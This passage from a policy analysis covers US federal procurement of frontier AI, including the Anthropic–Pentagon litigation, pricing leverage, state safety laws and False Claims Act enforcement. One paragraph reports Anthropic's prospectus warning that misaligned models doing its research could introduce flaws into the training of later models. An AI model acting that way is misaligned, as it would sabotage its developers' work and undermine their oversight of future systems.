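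The California court saw no emergency that could excuse the government for acting before Anthropic could respond. Section 4713 allows the government to give notice afterwards in urgent cases, and the D.C. Circuit found that it had given notice promptly. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) notes that it did not receive the written determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

The appeals court was also more reluctant to intervene in a military decision. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

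### Since the September ruling

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision on the petition by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

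The California ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. The California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban on civilian agencies using its technology and from Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors doing any business with it. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's attempted boycott.

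The practical effect on contractors could be broader than the legal one. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

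### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth's January policy applies to every AI supplier, so new Pentagon contracts with Anthropic's competitors should also allow any lawful use. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI seems to have kept some kind of protection. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to, and dismissed it as "safety theater".

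Amodei was criticising a direct competitor on the day he lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgment is weak evidence about how well the layer works. The court rulings do not describe the layer. If it consists of filters around the model, it might stop some requests that Anthropic's unenforceable policy could only forbid. But if the Pentagon can have the filters removed whenever they block a lawful request, they would do little to limit how it uses the model.

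Hegseth's remark that other vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns suggests that he expected to find suppliers who would accept his terms, though those vendors' contracts may still contain limits. Some of their employees disagreed with the government's approach, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic.

### When the seller writes the safeguard

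Anthropic's two limits lasted about two years because the Pentagon accepted them. No statute or regulation required them, and once the Pentagon objected, Anthropic had to give them up or risk losing the customer. It had already bargained away most of its other restrictions before Hegseth made any threat, which is the clearest evidence in the case that a buyer can use its purchasing power to remove safeguards. The licence in GSA's March draft would have done something similar for civilian purchases.

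Anthropic's refusal did not preserve its two limits in military use, because the Pentagon could turn to suppliers that would accept its terms. Winning in court would protect the company from punishment but would not restore the limits, since the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" in every contract. The California court stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and its order lets the government end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

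The D.C. Circuit's decision could also affect safeguards inside the model. The majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude among the reasons for treating it as a risk. If the ruling stands, developers that want military business may have an incentive to train their government models to refuse less. The strength of that incentive is unclear, because the court also relied on the contract dispute and the question about the military operation.

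If a statute prohibited a particular kind of surveillance or autonomous weapon, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it automatically, whichever company supplied the model.

This is a single, unusually personal case. It also concerns military systems, most of which OMB's AI purchasing memoranda do not cover. A benefits agency would rarely have reason to demand that its supplier lift a limit on autonomous weapons. But the dispute did affect civilian agencies, several of which dropped Claude within days of a social media post by the president.

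The case also shows that purchasing power has limits as a way to influence a frontier developer. Anthropic kept the two restrictions even though it estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

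## What a federal buyer can require of frontier developers

Anthropic gave up military sales to keep two limits in its usage policy, so the government cannot obtain every commitment it wants through procurement. Its leverage depends partly on how much a developer earns from federal sales, which seems to be little compared with the developer's other business. But many safeguards cost little, and developers already carry out some of them for other reasons.

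### What the government pays

GSA negotiates prices for the main frontier chatbots through OneGov, a programme under which it makes one agreement with each software company for the whole government. In the first round, xAI charged only 42 cents per agency, Google 47 cents and OpenAI $1.

Federal prices are moving closer to commercial ones. Until the end of 2028, OpenAI will charge half its usual rate for tokens, the units of text a model processes, according to Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026). Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with a 40% discount on tokens, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google extended its deal again in November after its 47-cent offer ran out, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

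Low prices save taxpayers money but weaken the government's influence over safeguards. Suppose a developer charges $100 for a service that costs $40 to provide. It earns $60, and might spend part of that on safeguards to keep the customer. At half price it earns $10. GSA credits OneGov's AI deals with saving $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA could have asked for smaller discounts and stronger safeguards, though developers might not have agreed.

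Neither of the new deals commits agencies to spend anything, so the benefits agency could stop buying as soon as an update went wrong. But it also can't offer a guaranteed sale in exchange for a better reporting requirement.

Cheap offers can also make agencies dependent on a product before they have negotiated its terms. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under its earlier agreements. If the benefits agency has built its assistant on one model and trained staff to use it, its threat to switch vendors is less convincing.

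OpenAI's new agreement ends 20 days before the next presidential inauguration. Whoever negotiates the next one can change the safeguards along with the price.

### How much a condition can cost

A simple calculation gives a rough limit on what a seller would accept. Let *f* be the federal share of a company's revenue and *m* the profit margin on federal sales. If refusing a condition would cost the company its federal sales and nothing else, it gains by accepting any condition that costs less than

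*f* × *m* × total revenue.

With illustrative values of 1% for *f* and 50% for *m*, the limit is 0.5% of revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion would accept a condition costing up to $50 million a year.

Figures for actual federal sales are scarce. The best substitutes are contract ceilings, which limit what an agency may spend and can far exceed what it does spend. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. OpenAI's had the same ceiling over roughly one year, according to the Defense Department's June 2025 contract announcement.

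Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was just over $5 billion in August 2025, according to its funding announcement the following month. By 31 October 2026 it had grown to about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put her company's annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, and the current figure is probably much higher.

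The table assumes a 50% margin and spending up to the full ceiling. Its last row shows what the Pentagon agreement would have been worth to Anthropic if it had continued.

| Case | Yearly revenue | Federal sales per year | Federal share | Limit as share of revenue | Limit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative company | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% | 0.5% | $50 million |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | $5 billion | $100 million | 2% | 1% | $50 million |
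| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | $200 million | 1% | 0.5% | $100 million |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | $81 billion | $100 million | 0.12% | 0.06% | $50 million |

The limit in dollars is the margin multiplied by federal sales, so it stayed at $50 million while Anthropic grew, but it fell from 1% of the company's revenue to 0.06%. A contract that mattered to Anthropic in 2025 would have been easy to give up a year later.

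The margin is a guess. At 25%, Anthropic's limit would be $25 million, and at 75%, $75 million. Anthropic told investors it was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter of 2026, with revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). But company-wide profit is the wrong measure of this margin, because a developer has to pay for most of its research whether or not it has federal customers.

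The ceilings also don't cover sales to civilian agencies or purchases through cloud platforms. Federal sales would have to reach about $810 million a year to make up 1% of Anthropic's October run rate. That is eight times the yearly average of its Pentagon ceiling.

A limit of $50 million a year would pay for 100 specialists at $500,000 each to test models, write reports and answer agencies' questions, but it would not cover much delay. Anthropic's revenue run rate is $6.75 billion a month, so losing 1% of one month's revenue because a condition held up a new model would cost the company $67.5 million. Requirements for documents and notices fit easily within the limit, but waiting periods and restrictions on training may not.

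### What the calculation leaves out

Developers have accepted deals that the calculation would rule out. Several competed for the business even though a price of 42 cents per agency yields no profit. They presumably expected to profit from later sales, since employees who get used to one assistant may want to keep it.

Refusing can also cost a developer far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least 20 times the yearly value of its Pentagon contract ceiling. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). Anthropic refused anyway, so financial pressure does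 not always secure a developer's agreement.

The government has other ways to pressure a developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its top models offline, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whose access officials had to approve one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies have no room to refuse once the White House sees a model as a national security risk.

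A developer negotiating over a contract clause knows that the same government can restrict its exports, so it may accept terms that the sale alone would not justify. But those concessions may not last once the pressure ends.

Only new costs should count towards the limit. If a state law already makes a developer write a safety report, sending a copy to the benefits agency costs almost nothing.

Uncertainty about what a contract condition will cost makes it more expensive to a developer. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns could vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. The same reasoning can apply to contract terms. Suppose one condition will certainly cost $10 million, while another has a 1% chance of costing $1 billion. Both have an expected cost of $10 million,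 but the second has a standard deviation of about $100 million. If λ is 0.1, the developer would treat the second condition as costing about $20 million.

This may be why sellers wanted GSA to cap the cost of removing their AI. Sellers might accept a stronger safeguard if the agency limits the penalty for breaking it.

### Resellers, platforms and commercial terms

OMB acknowledged in M-26-04 that what an agency can learn through a reseller or cloud platform depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate".

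Intermediaries also reduce the money at stake for the developer. Suppose the benefits agency pays a cloud platform $10 million and the developer receives $3 million of that. Only the profit on the $3 million gives the developer a reason to cooperate. The platform has more to lose, because it may also sell the government storage and security services. It could refuse to list models whose developers won't answer agencies' questions, but it might then lose popular models to a rival platform.

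OpenAI's OneGov deal partly solves the problem, because agencies can buy from OpenAI directly as well as through resellers and cloud marketplaces. Buying directly would give the benefits agency a contract with the company that knows how the model works.

Some open-weight models have no seller to bargain with. OMB does not require agencies to apply M-26-04 to a model they obtain under a free open-source licence, but it tells them to check the model themselves before using it.

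Federal law also steers agencies towards the terms that private customers get. Under the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, contracts for commercial products should, as far as practicable, include only clauses that carry out a law or executive order or are consistent with standard commercial practice. A long-standing FAR rule also generally lets sellers of commercial software withhold technical information that they do not customarily give the public. Will reported that Palantir made a similar argument against GSA's June draft, calling the draft's duties "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices in the commercial market".

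Agencies can approve exceptions to these rules, and a president can create the legal basis for a clause by executive order, as President Trump did for the Unbiased AI Principles. Commercial practice also changes. When developers publish model cards for all their customers, an agency's request for one is not unusual, though the agency would have more trouble defending a demand for unpublished test results.

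### Which demands are realistic

The table ranks six possible demands from most to least feasible. The order is a judgment based on their likely cost, how much they would interfere with the developer's other business, and whether sellers have accepted something similar.

| Demand | Has a federal text asked for it? | Does it reach models the company never sells? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing documents | Yes, M-26-04 | Only if the documents cover them |
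| Notice of changes and incidents | Yes, GSA's clause | No |
| Government testing of the product | Yes, M-25-22 and GSA's clause | No |
| Testing before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not as a purchasing condition; a 2026 order set up a separate voluntary scheme | Yes, if the condition covers all of a developer's advanced models |
| Security for model weights | Yes, a defence statute | Partly, if the same systems store them |
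| Limits on training or internal use | Only narrow ones, on government data and accuracy | Yes, if the condition covers the whole company |

A developer can send the benefits agency its existing model card at almost no cost. OMB lets agencies use such documents to compare offers if the solicitation says so. The agency could then score a developer higher for sharing detailed test results without requiring them. This may work better than a strict rule because a developer that refuses loses points and may lose the sale, but the agency does not have to exclude it. The short-lived red-teaming terms in M-24-18 were more demanding.

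**Notice of changes and incidents.** GSA's requirement of seven-day notice for weakened guardrails stayed in all three drafts, which suggests that sellers can accept it. A developer needs a process for deciding which changes count, which takes more work than sending a document, but most large developers probably track such changes anyway.

In government testing, the agency does most of the work, and the developer can keep its methods secret. The main constraint is probably agencies' shortage of skilled staff. The new OneGov pricing might add another, because running thousands of test questions uses tokens that the agency may have to pay for. Agencies could ask for a free testing allowance, which would be inexpensive to provide.

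The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor early access to major models for testing before release. Neither OMB's purchasing memoranda nor GSA's clause makes such testing a condition of sale.

The closest federal policy is Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which created a voluntary scheme led by the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14,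 according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That preference for a shorter period fits the earlier calculation that delay costs a developer more than paperwork does.

The scheme has large gaps. It exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The tests that decide which models it covers address cyberattacks but not biological weapons. In September the White House had still not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not judge what developers had agreed to.

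Agencies could prefer developers that take part in the voluntary scheme, or buy only from them. A developer already in the scheme would face little extra cost, and its voluntary practice would become a contractual promise. The president's order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". A purchasing condition would be different, because a developer could still release a model without selling it to an agency. But some developers might object if an agency made the voluntary scheme they joined compulsory in practice.

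**Security for model weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and to put them into its acquisition rules. A statute is a stronger legal basis for such requirements than an OMB memorandum, and any buyer of military AI has reason to want protection against theft. The requirements could also protect models the Pentagon never buys, if the developer stores them on the same systems as the models it sells to the Pentagon.

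Strong security is expensive, however, and can slow down a developer's own researchers. The Pentagon would also need someone to check that developers comply, and in July 2026 it suspended the part of its cybersecurity programme that relied on outside assessors. Civilian agencies have asked for less. In M-26-04, OMB tells them to avoid demanding model weights, which is sensible because every extra copy could be stolen.

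GSA's clause already restricts training on government data and calls for reasonable efforts to train models for accuracy. Neither term would stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

A developer's internal use of its models matters because it can cause harm before any sale. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It warns that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, could introduce flaws into the training of later models. A contract for the benefits assistant is a poor way to address this risk. Most of a developer's internal research has little to do with the agency's own use, so a broad limit on internal use would be more open to legal challenge. Complying could also cost the developer far more than the contract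 is worth.

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, separate from procurement, on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). An agency could ask whether a seller that signed the accord has kept its commitments, which would be easier than negotiating new limits.

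### State laws that apply without a sale

Three states have passed laws that bind large frontier developers whether or not they sell anything to a government.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and manage the dangers of using their models internally. They must also submit summaries of their assessments of internal risks to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

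New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold, requires safety frameworks, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

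These laws cover much more of a developer's business than any federal purchasing rule. SB 53 applies to unreleased models and internal use, where a purchasing condition is hardest to justify. The state regulates the developer directly, without a reseller in between, and the developer can't avoid the law by declining a sale.

State fines are modest. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while losing a $100 million contract at a 50% margin would cost the developer $50 million in profit. But comparing the penalties understates the force of the state laws, because companies usually assume they must obey a law but can refuse a contract.

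A purchasing rule still handles ordinary failures better than SB 53, which is aimed at catastrophic harm. If the benefits assistant gave hundreds of people wrong answers about eligibility, that would probably not be a critical safety incident under the law. The agency's own contract must therefore require a report of such failures and give the agency the right to test the assistant and stop using it.

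State and federal requirements can also support each other. A developer that already reports to New York within 72 hours could send federal customers the same report with little extra work. A framework published for California makes it easier for an agency to argue that such documents are ordinary commercial practice.

Congress could override the state laws, and the administration has pressed for this since a December 2025 order, discussed in Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026). Developers are divided. According to Gao, OpenAI wants similar laws in California, New York and Illinois to become the basis for a single national standard that replaces state rules. Anthropic opposes replacing state rules with anything weaker. Google has proposed that an independent, industry-backed body check voluntary safety audits under federal supervision.

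If Congress overrode the state laws, federal contracts with the same duties could remain in force. They would bind fewer companies and cover fewer models, but they could keep some reporting in place. An agency would have to spell out the duties in the contract, because a promise to comply with SB 53 might have little effect once SB 53 no longer applied.

### Liability for false statements

A contract promise has little force if nobody checks it. The False Claims Act gives some people outside the contracting office a reason to check. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government, or causes someone else to do so, is liable for three times the government's loss, plus more than $14,000 for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth.

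Suppose a developer's documents say it tested the model behind the benefits assistant for dangerous errors, but its managers knew the team had skipped the tests. A reseller passes the documents to the agency and bills it. The developer has no contract with the agency and never billed the government, but it could be liable under the Act for causing the false claim.

Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. An engineer who knows what a developer's tests found may be much better placed than a contracting officer to spot a false statement. In 2022, for example, the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a suit under the Act in which a former security manager accused it of misrepresenting its compliance with federal cybersecurity rules.

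Liability can also outlast an administration. The government or a whistleblower generally has six years to sue, and in some circumstances up to ten. A developer that lied about its testing in 2026 could face a lawsuit in the 2030s, even if OMB had since withdrawn the requirement.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement material in a contract does not settle the question. M-26-04's materiality term therefore helps the government's case but does not guarantee a win. The Court added that if the government keeps paying despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. If the benefits agency ignored several late incident reports and paid every bill, a later case would be much harder to win.

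Near-zero prices also reduce the damages. Triple damages on a 42-cent deal are $1.26, so nearly all the liability would come from the fixed penalty. Even on a $2 million order, a seller could argue that the assistant mostly worked and that the government lost far less than it paid.

The Act also punishes false statements rather than unsafe products, so a developer that truthfully reports poor test results has not broken it. Vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" are hard to enforce this way because a developer can usually point to some effort. Precise statements are easier to enforce, such as one that a named test took place on a given date. But a developer worried about lawsuits may promise less and write shorter documents.

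The attorney general can also ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's case, so an administration that disliked a safeguard could weaken this form of enforcement. An administration that favored the neutrality principle could use the Act to threaten developers over their models' political answers, although it would struggle to prove that a company had knowingly lied about something so subjective.

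### Buying jointly with states and allies

Adding buyers is one way to increase leverage. OpenAI's new OneGov deal is also open to state, local and tribal governments, which extends access to about 23 million people, more than six times the 3.5 million federal employees GSA counts. If spending per person were the same, a $50 million limit would rise to about $330 million. This illustration is optimistic because many of those employees may never use ChatGPT.

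So far governments have shared prices more than safeguards. GSA could add common safety terms to the deals that set those prices and let states adopt the terms. Cities and states have begun to work on such terms themselves. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José helped found, publishes a standard fact sheet for AI vendors and a model vendor agreement. An EU network of public buyers has published model contract clauses for AI.

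A common form would be especially useful to the cities whose vendors refused to share accuracy figures. A developer can ignore one city, but it has more reason to answer when hundreds of customers ask the same question in the same words. The form would also save the developer work, since one answer would serve them all. As with green building, a shared standard might help private buyers too.

Tomei and colleagues argue for standardised AI disclosures on similar grounds. Insurers, auditors and investors could use the same information as public buyers, so developers would have reasons to provide it that did not depend on any one government's policy. Joint standards might therefore survive a change of president better than an OMB memorandum, because states and allies could keep asking for the disclosures after federal agencies had stopped.

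Agreement on a common standard would be difficult at present. Many states and allied governments want vendors to test for discrimination, while the administration has cut such terms from its own guidance. In M-26-04, OMB suggests that agencies ask whether a developer changed its model to comply with another government's rules, which treats foreign and state requirements as a possible source of bias. A common standard might have to leave out everything controversial and cover only documents, incident notices and security. States that go ahead alone have some protection, because the December 2025 order exempted state purchasing and use of AI from its proposal to override state laws.

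### Whether strict terms drive sellers away

The main objection to demanding more is that companies may stop selling to the government. Agencies would then have fewer and perhaps worse products, and the safeguards would apply to no one. Some companies made a version of this threat over GSA's clause.

The risk is greater for small companies and resellers. A small company may have no legal team to study a new clause, and a reseller may be unable to promise anything the developer won't confirm. Strict terms on closed models could also push agencies towards free open models, which are exempt from M-26-04's requirements and have no seller to report faults.

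Recent agreements suggest that the largest developers will tolerate moderate terms. OpenAI signed its new agreement in September 2026, after GSA had published two drafts of the clause. Anthropic signed its own on 27 October, eight days after the clause became mandatory and while it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Google extended its deal three weeks later. These agreements may have been made under older contracts that did not yet contain the clause, but all three companies knew it was coming.

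Developers' willingness to sign does not prove that they would accept much more. GSA had already dropped the terms that sellers disliked most, and a company that accepts a seven-day notice might still refuse a limit on training. An agency can reduce the risk of refusal by trying a demanding term in one large contract, or by giving extra points to bidders that accept it, before GSA imposes it on everyone. If no capable developer bids, the agency can drop the term and run the competition again.
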